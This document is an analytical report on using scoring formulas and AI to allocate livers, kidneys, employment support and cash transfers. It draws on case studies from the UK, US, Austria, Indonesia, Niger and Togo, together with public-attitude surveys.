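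A *Financial Times* investigation that November, which Narayanan and colleagues recount, focused on how the service had treated Meredith. She found out by accident that a score would decide her place. Her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She worked out the effect of age with a calculator that an academic surgeon had put online. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling suggests that it was very hard for them to do so, but not impossible.

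The lack of an explanation or an appeal gave Meredith reason to doubt the service's legitimacy as well as the fairness of its ranking.

Trivedi and Heaton both raised an objection about responsibility. Younger patients have often had liver disease since birth or childhood, while older patients more often developed it through drinking or other habits. A longer time limit would not resolve this objection, because a life-year counts the same whoever is to blame for the disease. Narayanan and colleagues point out that no committee would want to decide how heavily to penalize drinkers, so formulas tend to leave out such considerations.

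The service replied that it had to prevent deaths. Olive McGowan, its chief nurse, defended ranking by need, telling BBC News that the service gives livers to "those who are most in need". Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. That is true if the number of livers stays the same, but it applies equally to the 2018 change.

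In April 2025 seven patient organisations responded jointly to the service's five-year review. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) lists their requests, including publishing the calculation and having it peer-reviewed, reconsidering the weight given to age, and adding quality of life to the score. The score counts days alive and gives no weight to suffering on the waiting list. One patient, who received a liver at 27, described having secretly planned to die if life on the list got any worse.

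NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, an official record from June 2025, says that patients can question their ranking and ask for human intervention, and that doctors make the final decision on every offer. However, that decision is only whether to accept a liver for the top-ranked patient, so doctors can't use it to move a patient up the list.

The review's draft recommendations of September 2025 went much further. They include a need-based score that would take in quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, a tool for calculating scores and an appeals process. PSC Support's reply, *NLOS*, describes and endorses them. The charity is for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that usually appears in early or middle adulthood. It also wants doctors to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. This discretion has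 let doctors help patients whom the existing score disadvantages, and it protects those patients until a new formula has proved itself.

In December 2025 the service's medical director announced that the review was complete and its recommendations would now be put into practice (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 criticism of the cancer model, would help lead the work. After about eight years of ranking patients by predicted benefit, the UK was preparing to switch to an openly needs-based score.

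### The US proposal to rank kidney patients by life years

American planners considered an expected-benefit rule without a five-year limit, and it drew objections from the other end of the age range. According to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, a federal rule in 2000 required the national transplant network to balance efficient use of organs with fair access, which began more than a decade of argument about how to allocate kidneys. One proposal was to rank patients by life years from transplant, which *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines as expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival without one.

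Kidney patients can live for years on dialysis, so the ranking depends less on who is about to die. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 years with a new kidney and 18 on dialysis, while a 65-year-old would live 13 years with a new kidney and 6 on dialysis. The younger patient would gain 17 years and the older one 7, so the younger patient goes first. Older people have fewer years left to gain, so a rule that counts all of those years will usually rank them lower.

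In public comment, critics objected that this was age discrimination. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* reports that a formula maximising quality-adjusted life expectancy would also have given African-American patients lower priority, because their transplants fail more often.

In 2011 the network proposed a narrower plan. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival after a transplant. For the other 80% of kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority, so a 65-year-old would mostly be offered kidneys from donors aged 50 to 80. This plan used age even more openly, and people raised the same objection again.

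The compromise that took effect in 2014 still matched the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of patients expected to live longest, but it dropped the age bands. Waiting time remained the main factor, with extra priority for patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. Age still counts towards the survival estimate, so few older patients qualify for the best kidneys, but they compete for the rest largely on waiting time.

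Some people who dislike the principle still accept the compromise. In *Defining the ethical considerations surrounding kidney transplantation for frail and cognitively impaired patients*, many specialists in transplants for older people said it was unfair to favour those who would live longest, but most agreed that matching the healthiest organs with the healthiest patients was fair when organs were scarce. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on the book *Voices in the Code*, note that public participation improved the kidney rule but took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place.

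### Fair innings and equal claims

The fair innings argument, named after a batter's turn in cricket, holds that everyone should have the chance of a life of normal length before anyone gets help to live longer. If a normal life is 70 years, a person who dies at 30 has had less than half of it. On this view, the young have priority because they have had fewer years, whether or not they would gain more.

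A fair-innings rule can conflict with benefit ranking. If a liver would give a 30-year-old five more years and a 65-year-old ten, the 65-year-old would benefit more, but the fair-innings rule would choose the 30-year-old, who would otherwise die 35 years younger. The rule is a form of need ranking that measures need over a whole life instead of by present illness.

Supporters can add that such a rule treats everyone alike over time, since each person has priority when young and loses it later. But this is true only for people who live under the rule from youth. Someone already 65 when it begins is disadvantaged without ever having had priority.

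On the equal-claims view, age gives nobody a stronger claim. A 65-year-old who dies without a liver transplant loses everything they have left, as a 30-year-old does, and may want to live just as much. In *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, many British kidney patients favoured the young because they had yet to live their lives, but others thought nobody should get an advantage. "Just because you're older, you still want to live," said one woman waiting for a kidney.

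If all patients had strictly equal claims, someone who stood to gain a month would get the same priority as someone who stood to gain 40 years, which few people would accept. A defender of equal claims can set a minimum benefit and treat everyone above it equally, perhaps by using a lottery or a queue. The UK liver list already has such a minimum, since doctors admit only patients whom they expect to live at least five years after a transplant. The British Liver Trust says that counting waiting time does not serve need, utility or benefit. But it does let every patient's claim grow at the same rate, which may explain why the American kidney system kept it.

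### What a UK survey found about AI and livers

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of British adults, with 172 responses analysed. Of these respondents, 69.2% considered AI acceptable for allocating livers, compared with 84.3% for medicine generally. Most expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans. But 73.3% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 61.6% agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare. Respondents who were more worried about dehumanisation tended to find AI less acceptable.

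The researchers asked half the participants which factors a transplant committee should use, and the other half which factors an AI should use. The answers barely differed:

| Most said it should affect priority | Most said it was irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Past crime |
| Likelihood of survival | Future crime |
| Life years gained | Future contribution to society |
| Being younger | Social disadvantage |
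| Quality of life | Gender |
| Taking medication as directed in future | |
| Lower past and future alcohol use | |

These participants therefore accepted expected benefit as one consideration among several. They also wanted to count quality of life and alcohol use, which the UK score leaves out. They did not have to say how much of one factor they would give up for another. The five-year limit matters because urgency and life years gained can favor different patients, and the survey did not test what people would choose in those cases. Participants were also split on how to build the system, with 40.7% preferring an AI that learned from past human decisions and 34.9% preferring one programmed with explicit objectives.

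The result is encouraging for AI allocation, but it comes from a small online sample. The researchers asked about AI without offering a human alternative, and acknowledge that this may have made the answers more favourable. People can also affect the system by refusing to donate. Asked whether AI would make them less likely to donate, 72.7% disagreed and 10.5% agreed. If a tenth of donors withdrew, an AI would have to gain about 11% more life from each remaining liver to make up the loss.

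Participants ranked accuracy as the most important of five qualities in a decision-maker. Interpretability, meaning that people can understand its decisions, came fourth, ahead of empathy. Meredith and the patient organisations cared far more about understanding the score, perhaps because they had to live with the result. The two groups were closer on human control, as 87.2% of participants wanted a transplant committee to be able to overrule the AI.

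## Austria's scoring of jobseekers, and what benefit claimants say about AI

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced that it would score unemployed people by their chance of finding work. The score would guide who got costly help, such as training for a skilled trade. The service planned to spend most on people with middling prospects, because it expected the money to achieve the most there. An adviser could overrule the score, which is the kind of human control that most participants in the liver survey wanted.

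### How the score worked

The AMS used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It made two predictions for each jobseeker, one short-term and one long-term. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, set out the thresholds that sorted people into three groups:

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
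|---|---|---|
| High | Above 66% for at least 90 days' work in the next 7 months | Less, since most would find work anyway |
| Medium | Everyone else | Most of the spending |
| Low | Below 25% for at least 180 days' work in the next 24 months | Less from the AMS, and referral to an outside organisation |

Jobseekers under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. For everyone else, one percentage point could decide how much help they got.

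Accounts differ on how much support the low group would have lost. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) says the group would have received no support measures from the AMS itself. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the group could still use 90% to 95% of the measures and lost only expensive specialist training.

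The model used a person's sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments, occupation, work history and length of unemployment, as well as the local job market. Caring responsibilities also counted against women, but not men. The head of the AMS justified this by saying caring had hardly any effect on men's prospects. The model left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, so advisers would have had to consider those themselves.

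In the version of the logistic regression that the AMS published, being a woman had a weight of −0.14, which multiplies the odds of finding work by about 0.87. If a man had a 67% chance of finding work in the short term, an otherwise identical woman would have a 64% chance. He would be in the high group and she in the medium group, so the negative weight would bring her more support.

At the lower threshold, a negative weight can reduce the support a jobseeker gets. If the long-term model had used the same weight, a man with a 27% chance would have stayed in the medium group, while an otherwise identical woman would have had a 24% chance and dropped into the low group. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that the model's biases could in theory bring disadvantaged jobseekers more support. That is true of those near the upper threshold,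 but the most disadvantaged are more likely to be near the lower one.

### Why the score did not measure benefit

The AMS justified its plan by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the job prospects of people in the high or low groups, so large investments in either group were not cost-effective. This is close to ranking people by how much they would benefit, whereas ranking by need would have put the low group first.

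However, the score predicted only whether someone would find work. Unlike the UK liver score, it did not compare a person's prospects with and without help. These invented figures show why that matters:

| | High group | Medium group | Low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of work without a programme | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Chance with a programme, if the AMS was right | 81% | 60% | 17% |
| Chance with a programme, if the AMS was wrong | 81% | 56% | 27% |

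Suppose a place on a programme costs €6,000. If the AMS was right, each extra person in work costs €60,000 in the medium group and €300,000 in the low group. If it was wrong, the costs are €100,000 in the medium group and €50,000 in the low group, so the low group should come first. Nobody can tell which case holds from a score that estimates only the top row. The AMS's estimates of that row were also mixed with the effects of programmes, because the model learned from past jobseekers, some of whom had been on one.

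Economists at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research checked the assumption. While the AMS was still planning the national launch, they warned in *The Suitability of AMS Profiling as an Instrument* that existing studies of the programmes' effects gave little reason to expect a gain from the change. In *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) later found that employment programmes helped people with low prospects more than people with medium ones, and that training was not consistently less effective for the low group. They concluded that the AMS should keep its focus on the most disadvantaged, for efficiency as well as fairness.

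On this evidence, ranking jobseekers by either benefit or need would have favoured the low group for employment programmes. So someone could have opposed the Austrian plan while supporting spending money where it does the most good. The public dispute was about a system that its owners called efficient but had not built to measure the effect their efficiency argument depended on.

### The objections and the court cases

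Critics said that the AMS had not explained the system properly, that jobseekers had no good way to challenge a result, and that the score would stigmatise people and reinforce discrimination. Allhutter and colleagues describe how the discrimination could worsen over time. If the model gives a group low scores, its members get less support and fewer of them find work. The next version of the model is trained on those results and gives the group even lower scores. Advisers could interrupt this cycle, but only if they often disagreed with the score.

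The AMS replied that its predictions captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. A model that ignored discrimination by employers would indeed overestimate some people's chances. But an accurate prediction doesn't determine how much help someone should get. If employers treat a woman unfairly, her poor prospects could be a reason to give her more help, whereas the AMS planned to treat them as a reason to give her less if she was near the bottom threshold.

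Achterhold and colleagues tested the model on data about young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it put more than 30% of them in the wrong group. It tended to put women in the high group by mistake, which would have cost them support. Deleting the negative weight for women would have raised their scores and made this error more common. Most other corrections reduced the bias with little loss of accuracy. The results may not hold for older jobseekers, who have longer work histories for a model to learn from, and the youngest people in the test might have kept their support anyway.

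In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021, when the AMS had planned to make it compulsory for advisers. The authority said no law clearly allowed this kind of profiling. It also feared that advisers would sometimes just adopt the score. A computer would then in effect be making the decision, which EU data protection law restricts.

The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned the judgment in December 2023. That same month, the EU's top court ruled in a case about credit scores that a score can count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive role in what happens next. The AMS case went back to the Federal Administrative Court, which ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment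 Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

The second ruling depended on how much the advisers actually decided. PPC Land reports that they had to interview each jobseeker before making an assessment, could see the reasons for the model's result, and could correct it. The software could not undo their corrections, and the AMS monitored whether advisers were accepting scores routinely. Each office had an ombudsman for complaints. In principle, Austrian jobseekers would have had someone who could change the result and somewhere to complain about it, both of which Sarah Meredith lacked when she was waiting for a liver.

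The AMS won the ruling after it had already scrapped the system. It had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and lost work worth about €2.5 million, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the service would not revive the system and that anyone starting today would probably use AI instead of regression. As of 2026, the AMS has no scoring system.

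The dispute over the system produced little evidence of what jobseekers thought, although they had the most at stake. The courts decided only whether the system was lawful, and the early critics whom Achterhold and colleagues cite were researchers, journalists and privacy groups.

### Does a cost-effectiveness argument change people's minds?

*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) tested whether people judge a similar allocation differently after thinking about its costs and benefits. In the study, 109 science and engineering students in Zurich considered an imaginary American agency that used predictions to allocate job coaching, at $10,000 a place. The scenario avoided the main flaw in the Austrian score by assuming that nobody could find work without coaching, so a person's chance of work after coaching was also the benefit of coaching them.

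The agency's algorithm gave coaching to 88% of white jobseekers and 67% of Black jobseekers. About 69% of all white jobseekers got coaching and then a job, compared with 46% of all Black jobseekers. The students rated how fair the allocation was, chose a measure for comparing the two groups, calculated the gap on that measure, and then rated the fairness again.

About half the students, 55 of them, had guidance when they chose their measure. They were asked to decide who benefits from coaching, and then whether people who would not find a job deserved coaching as much as people who would. The guidance included cost-effectiveness as a possible reason to say no. Of the 55, 31 chose to compare only people who would find a job, and 24 chose to count everyone. The prospective jurors who chose between colon-cancer tests split about as evenly.

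The guidance did change which measures the students chose. Without it, the least popular measure was the share of each group who got coaching and then a job. The guidance made that measure more popular, but only 10 of the 55 guided students (18%) chose it, and a student who answered the guidance questions at random would have ended up with it about 17% of the time. The change may therefore be due as much to how the questions were laid out as to the argument about costs and benefits.

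The guidance had no detectable effect on how fair the students thought the allocation was. The larger the gap they calculated between Black and white jobseekers, the less fair they rated it. An agency might persuade people to think in terms of cost-effectiveness, but they might still dislike the result, as Oregon's commissioners did. However, a study of 109 students could easily miss a small effect, and they were judging a programme in another country that they would never need.

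### What benefit claimants say

In 2022, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked welfare claimants and non-claimants in two countries whether a public servant or an AI should decide benefit claims (*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, 2024). The AI was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

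| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20%, in a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity | 48%, in a sample balanced on purpose |
| Wait for a public servant's decision | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time saved by the AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks |
| Extra wrongful rejections by the AI | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% |
| Loss of accuracy accepted for one week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
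| How much less willing claimants were to use the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

The accepted loss of accuracy implies how bad participants considered a wrongful rejection compared with waiting. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. On the British figure, the average participant would accept an AI that wrongly rejected 50 more of them if the other 950 got their money a week sooner. That treats one wrongful rejection as roughly as bad as 19 weeks of waiting, compared with about 41 weeks on the American figure.

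This is expected-value reasoning, and its result depends on how much harm a rejection does. Someone with savings might lose little while they reapply, but someone without them might fall behind on the rent and lose their home. If claimants expect more harm from a rejection than non-claimants do, they can be warier of the AI without objecting to weighing harms against benefits.

The gap between the groups was modest, at under 6 points on a 100-point scale, and it almost disappeared for some combinations of speed and accuracy. But claimants were less willing on average to accept the AI for every combination the researchers tested. Some of the reluctance was unrelated to errors, since British participants still leaned slightly towards a public servant, with an average answer of 45.4, when the AI was just as fast and accurate.

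The average in a representative poll would mostly reflect the views of people who don't claim benefits, and so would a government system tuned to that average. Claimants made up about a fifth of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was about 1 point from the non-claimants' answer and nearly 5 points from the claimants'.

The researchers asked some non-claimants to imagine being claimants and predict their answers, and asked some claimants to predict non-claimants' answers. In Britain, they paid participants for accurate guesses. British non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Non-claimants did no better if they knew claimants or had claimed other benefits in the past.

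The American evidence for this asymmetry is weaker, because American claimants also misjudged non-claimants, by 4.8 points, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The British evidence is more reliable, because Dong and colleagues predicted the result beforehand and surveyed similar numbers of claimants and non-claimants. The British result is a reason for caution about every survey in which bystanders judge how an AI should allocate aid, including the British survey about livers.

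Some participants in the British study were also told that claimants could appeal if they thought the AI had wrongly rejected them. They believed this, but it made no difference to how willing they were to use the AI. That is odd, because the liver patients' organisations asked for an appeals process. One possible reason is that an appeal takes time, and a claimant has to live without the money until it succeeds.

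In both groups, people who opposed the AI also tended to say they would trust the government less for using it. The correlation was 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. A badly chosen system could therefore reduce trust in the government as well as harm the claimants it rejects. But the surveys only covered an AI that checks who is entitled to a benefit and is never more accurate than a person, so they don't show how claimants would respond to one that made fewer mistakes, or one that ranked them by how much the money would help.

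Claimants have had reason to be wary of government algorithms. Over several years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. Its risk-scoring model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the affair left Dutch people more distrustful of official profiling. Dong and colleagues note that people who lose trust in one agency's AI also lose trust in other agencies' AI. Some people may also stop applying for benefits because they fear a false accusation. Even so, the scandal is weak evidence about how people would judge an AI that allocates help. A fraud model selects people to investigate and does not compare how much good the money would do for each of them. Its mistakes turn innocent people into suspects and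 can leave them in debt, whereas an allocation model's mistakes leave people without help they should have had. Much of the harm in the Netherlands also came from officials who demanded full repayment for small errors, which would have ruined families however the authority had selected them.

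## Cash transfers in Indonesia, Niger and Togo

European employment and tax offices hold years of records on the people they score, but governments in poorer countries often can't find out what a household earns, because most people work informally or for themselves. To decide who gets cash, these governments usually either estimate each household's poverty with a formula or ask neighbours who is poor. Researchers in Indonesia and Niger randomly assigned villages to one of these methods, then asked villagers who had received cash or been passed over what they thought of it.

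### Formulas and village meetings

A proxy means test starts from an existing survey of what households spend and what they own. Statisticians use it to find a formula that predicts spending per person from traits that are easy to see. Interviewers then record those traits for every household in the programme area. An invented formula might look like this:

predicted monthly spending per person = $50 + $10 (if brick walls) + $15 (if a motorbike) − $4 × (number of children)

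A family with brick walls, a motorbike and two children scores 50 + 10 + 15 − 8 = $67. The programme pays the households with the lowest scores until it runs out of places.

Walls and motorbikes are harder to hide from an interviewer than income, but they change slowly. If the father falls ill and stops earning, the family's score stays at $67 until it sells the motorbike. The neighbours may already know that he is ill. This local knowledge is the main argument for community selection, where villagers rank each other's households from poorest to richest. The usual worry is that local leaders will favour their friends and relatives.

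### The experiment in 640 Indonesian villages

Indonesia's national cash programme, launched in 2005 and renewed in 2008, reached about 19.2 million households, using lists from neighbourhood leaders and a proxy means test. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that weren't poor and that 47% of the poor got nothing. People distrusted the lists and protested, some village leaders resigned rather than defend them, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

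For *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government to compare three methods of choosing recipients in one neighbourhood in each of 640 villages. The neighbourhoods had 54 households on average. About 30% of households would receive a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage. The government set the number of recipients without regard to the method.

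In 209 villages, interviewers recorded 49 traits of each household, and a proxy means test determined who received the transfers. The government had fitted a separate formula for each district, and on average the formulas explained 48% of the variation in household spending.

In another 214 villages, residents decided at a meeting that 45% of households attended. They first discussed what made a household poor. A facilitator then went through the households in random order, asked whether each was better or worse off than the others, and hung its card on a string that ran from "poorest" to "most well-off". This took about an hour and 40 minutes. Nobody at the meeting knew how many households would be paid.

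The remaining 217 villages used a hybrid. Residents held the same kind of meeting, but interviewers then visited the lowest-ranked households, and the formula determined which of them were selected.

The researchers surveyed household spending beforehand and counted a household as poor if it spent less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. They counted it as an error when a poor household got nothing or a household above that line got paid. In the table, the figures for the meeting and the hybrid are the formula's average plus each method's estimated difference from it.

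| | Formula | Village meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the village comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the village head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Village heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Villagers who said a poor household was missing from the list | 57% | 38% | 59% |
| Cost per village, not counting residents' time | $146 | $65 | $166 |

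The formula missed 52% of the households below the poverty line and paid 18% of those above it. Because more households were above the line than below it, those above received roughly 40% of the payments. The error rate was three percentage points higher with the meetings, but the difference was only weakly significant. Most of the extra errors involved households close to the line, and the meetings identified the very poorest about as well as the formula did. In a simulation of a larger programme, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the meetings. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

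The methods differed much more in how people reacted to them. Comment boxes in the villages that held meetings collected about 60% fewer complaints. The same share of households, about 70%, got nothing under every method, so gratitude for the money can't explain the difference.

Attending the meeting doesn't seem to explain it either. In half of the community villages, the head invited at most seven people, and villagers there were just as satisfied. They may have liked the list itself, or knowing that local people had drawn it up. Villagers in the hybrid group also met and ranked everyone, but the households surveyed were no more satisfied than those under the formula alone. Consulting people may therefore do little to increase acceptance if a formula then determines the final list, although village heads preferred the hybrid to the formula.

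A payment of $3 might be too small to fight over, but *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, describes a second experiment in which selected households received almost $1,000 over six years. Villagers began with the formula's list of the poorest households and could add or remove names. Their choices again matched household spending slightly less closely than the formula's did, and people were again more satisfied. Indonesia then used village meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic to choose more than 8 million households for payments, but nobody tested a formula alongside them.

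### A different idea of poverty

Favouritism doesn't explain the meetings' extra errors in the first experiment. Village leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get money when a meeting chose the recipients than when the formula did, regardless of their spending. Tiredness may have contributed, because villagers placed the households they considered first more accurately than those they considered last.

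Alatas and colleagues conclude that villagers mainly had a different idea of poverty. Before the experiment, they had asked some villagers to rank one another in private and to place their own household on a ladder from poorest to richest. They then compared each method's list with these answers, using the same kind of rank correlation that tested Oregon's list, where +1 means perfect agreement:

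| Agreement with | Formula | Village meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' views of their own position | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The meetings moved the list away from spending and towards what villagers thought of each other and of themselves.

Among households with the same formula score, villagers' private rankings tended to place higher-spending households higher. Villagers therefore knew something about spending that the formula had missed. They seem to have produced this list because they chose to weigh other things as well, not because they didn't know what their neighbours spent.

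Among households with the same spending per person, they counted widows' households as poorer and large households as richer, presumably because members of a large household share a house and a kitchen. They also counted relatives of local leaders as richer, since these families can expect help in a bad year. In private, they also ranked households with a serious illness or disability as poorer. They did not give families lower priority for spending on alcohol and tobacco, whereas most people in the British liver survey wanted drinking to lower a patient's priority.

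Some of what the researchers counted as error was therefore disagreement about what to measure. Alatas and colleagues doubt that the formula's small advantage justifies overruling the villagers. A government could also keep the formula but set its weights to match communities' own rankings instead of household spending, as Follett and Henderson (2022) propose in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*. This would apply the villagers' standard to everyone, but the Indonesian hybrid suggests that villagers might still want to make the final choice.

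### Why people in Niger preferred a formula

In Niger, people who received no cash preferred formulas to community selection. For *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2021) randomly assigned 318 villages to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula that predicted which households would run short of food. The government programme paid about $17 a month for two years.

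Each village in the community group held an assembly that chose three committees of five people. The committees ranked every household separately, and the programme averaged their rankings. A few months after payments began, the researchers interviewed 1,250 households, including 639 that had received nothing. The figures below are for those 639, calculated in the same way as in the Indonesian table:

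| Answers from people who received nothing | Committees | Proxy means test | Food formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with the process | 65% | 66% | 74% |
| Want the same method next time | 65% | 75% | 79% |
| Believe a household that wasn't poor got the cash | 31% | 47% | 41% |

These answers come close to measuring legitimacy, because they show whether people would accept a method that had just excluded them. Recipients' answers are much less informative, since nearly all recipients were very satisfied whichever method was used.

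People who received nothing wanted to keep the formulas even though they were more likely to think a formula had paid the wrong households. Premand and Schnitzer trace this to distrust of the committees. Committee members' households were about 12 percentage points more likely to get the cash than other equally poor households. Of the people interviewed, 48% thought members tried to benefit themselves, and people who thought this were less willing to see committees used again.

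The proxy means test was also more accurate, since 93% of the households it chose were below the national poverty line, compared with 85% of those the committees chose. Niger's government therefore did not have to give up accuracy to get consent, whereas Indonesia's had to give up a little.

The behaviour of the people in charge is a more likely reason for the difference between Indonesia and Niger than the size of the payments or of the deciding group. Indonesian leaders' families were less likely to be paid when the village chose, while members of Niger's committees gained from their position. A formula written in the capital may be hard to understand, but villagers can't use it to choose their own households. The larger payments in Niger might have made people warier of their neighbours, but the second Indonesian experiment involved even more money, and villagers there still preferred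 to choose for themselves. The size of the deciding group doesn't explain the difference either, because the Indonesian meetings of seven people were as popular as the open ones.

No targeting method could have reached every poor household in Niger, because about 85% of the households surveyed were poor and the programme could cover about 40%. Under every method, more than three-quarters of people said that some poor household had been left out. In an earlier version of the study, Premand and Schnitzer (2018) point out that the differences between methods are small compared with the exclusion caused by a lack of money. Hunger is harder to target than low spending. The World Bank's Sahel programme SASPP reports that, once a region has been chosen, most formulas and community schemes find food-insecure households no better than a random draw would.

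### How much neighbours know

The case for community selection depends on villagers noticing when a neighbour becomes poorer. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, tested this in Central Java and found little evidence that they do.

Trachtman's *Are our neighbors really that nosy?* describes a study of 300 families in ten communities of 50 to 70 households, where people said they knew most of their neighbours very well. Each participant ranked ten other families by food spending, need for extra money and possessions, and earned more when the rankings matched the families' own survey answers. The matches were poor, and worse for spending and need than for possessions.

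Participants also had to say whether three other families had recently suffered a setback such as a bad harvest or a death. In 43% of cases they said they didn't know, and the rest of their answers were no better than guesses. When they ranked families for a $1 payment, their lists correlated at 0.89 with their own rankings of who owned most. Land, which an interviewer can record, mattered most to them.

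This conflicts less with Alatas and colleagues' findings than it seems to. In their data, among households with the same formula score, a household that ranked 10 places higher out of 100 in spending was only about 1.3 places higher in its neighbours' rankings. The villagers therefore had only a little information beyond the formula score. The Java study also covered just ten communities, and their families were fairly similar, which made them harder to rank than families in a mixed village.

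If neighbours know this little, community selection in Indonesia is probably popular more because of shared values and local control than because of better information. An allocation algorithm with up-to-date data might detect a failed harvest sooner than neighbours would, but that wouldn't give villagers the control they seemed to value.

### Satellite maps and phone records in Togo

Togo's government needed to get cash to people quickly when the pandemic shut down work in 2020, but it had no register of household traits for a proxy means test. Its programme, Novissi, began around the capital, Lomé, then expanded to poor rural areas using two kinds of machine learning.

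First, officials used poverty maps that a model had drawn from satellite images to choose 100 of the poorest of the country's 397 cantons (small administrative districts). People there registered by phone and had to give a voter ID number. A second model then ranked them. Researchers trained it by comparing some people's phone records with survey-based estimates of what they spent, then applied it to everyone else's records. The records covered the time, length and location of calls, as well as mobile data and mobile money, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024). The government and the charity GiveDirectly ran this stage and paid hundreds of thousands of people. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) dates it from November 2020 to August 2021.

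Aiken, Bellue and colleagues tested the phone model's accuracy in a 2022 article in *Nature*. Nowak reports the resulting exclusion errors:

| | Exclusion error |
|---|---|
| **Rural programme, aiming at the poorest 29%** | |
| Phone model | 53% |
| Paying everyone in the poorest areas | 55% to 67% |
| Random draw (calculated here) | 71% |
| **Simulation for the whole country** | |
| Phone model | 50% |
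| Proxy means test | about 37% |

The phone model was somewhat better than the options the government had in 2020, but clearly worse than a proxy means test, which the government didn't have. The results were similar on a second measure for the rural programme. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that, given one poor and one better-off person picked at random, the model ranks the poor one as poorer 70% of the time. Ranking people by their prefecture, a larger district, gets 64% of such pairs right, and guessing gets 50%. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) notes that the model's accuracy also varies by region.

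*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) reports a comparable test in Afghanistan of how well different data could identify the households in an anti-poverty programme. In pairs of one household in the programme and one outside it, the phone model correctly identified the programme household 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a list of household possessions.

A less accurate model can still be the better choice if it is cheap enough. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) examines this trade-off by comparing algorithms with surveys and community knowledge. In Togo, the phone model had an exclusion error of 50%, compared with 37% for a proxy means test. If a programme has as many places as there are poor people, half the payments would reach the poor under the phone model and 63% under the test. The survey needed for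 the test is then worth its cost only if it uses less than about a fifth of the budget, since 63% of four-fifths is about 50%. This rough estimate ignores the cost of training the phone model, but also the months that a national survey would take during an emergency.

There is little direct evidence of what Togolese people thought about the method. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* examines privacy in rural Togo, not whether people accepted the ranking when it excluded them. The number of people who registered is weak evidence of approval, since those in need had little choice.

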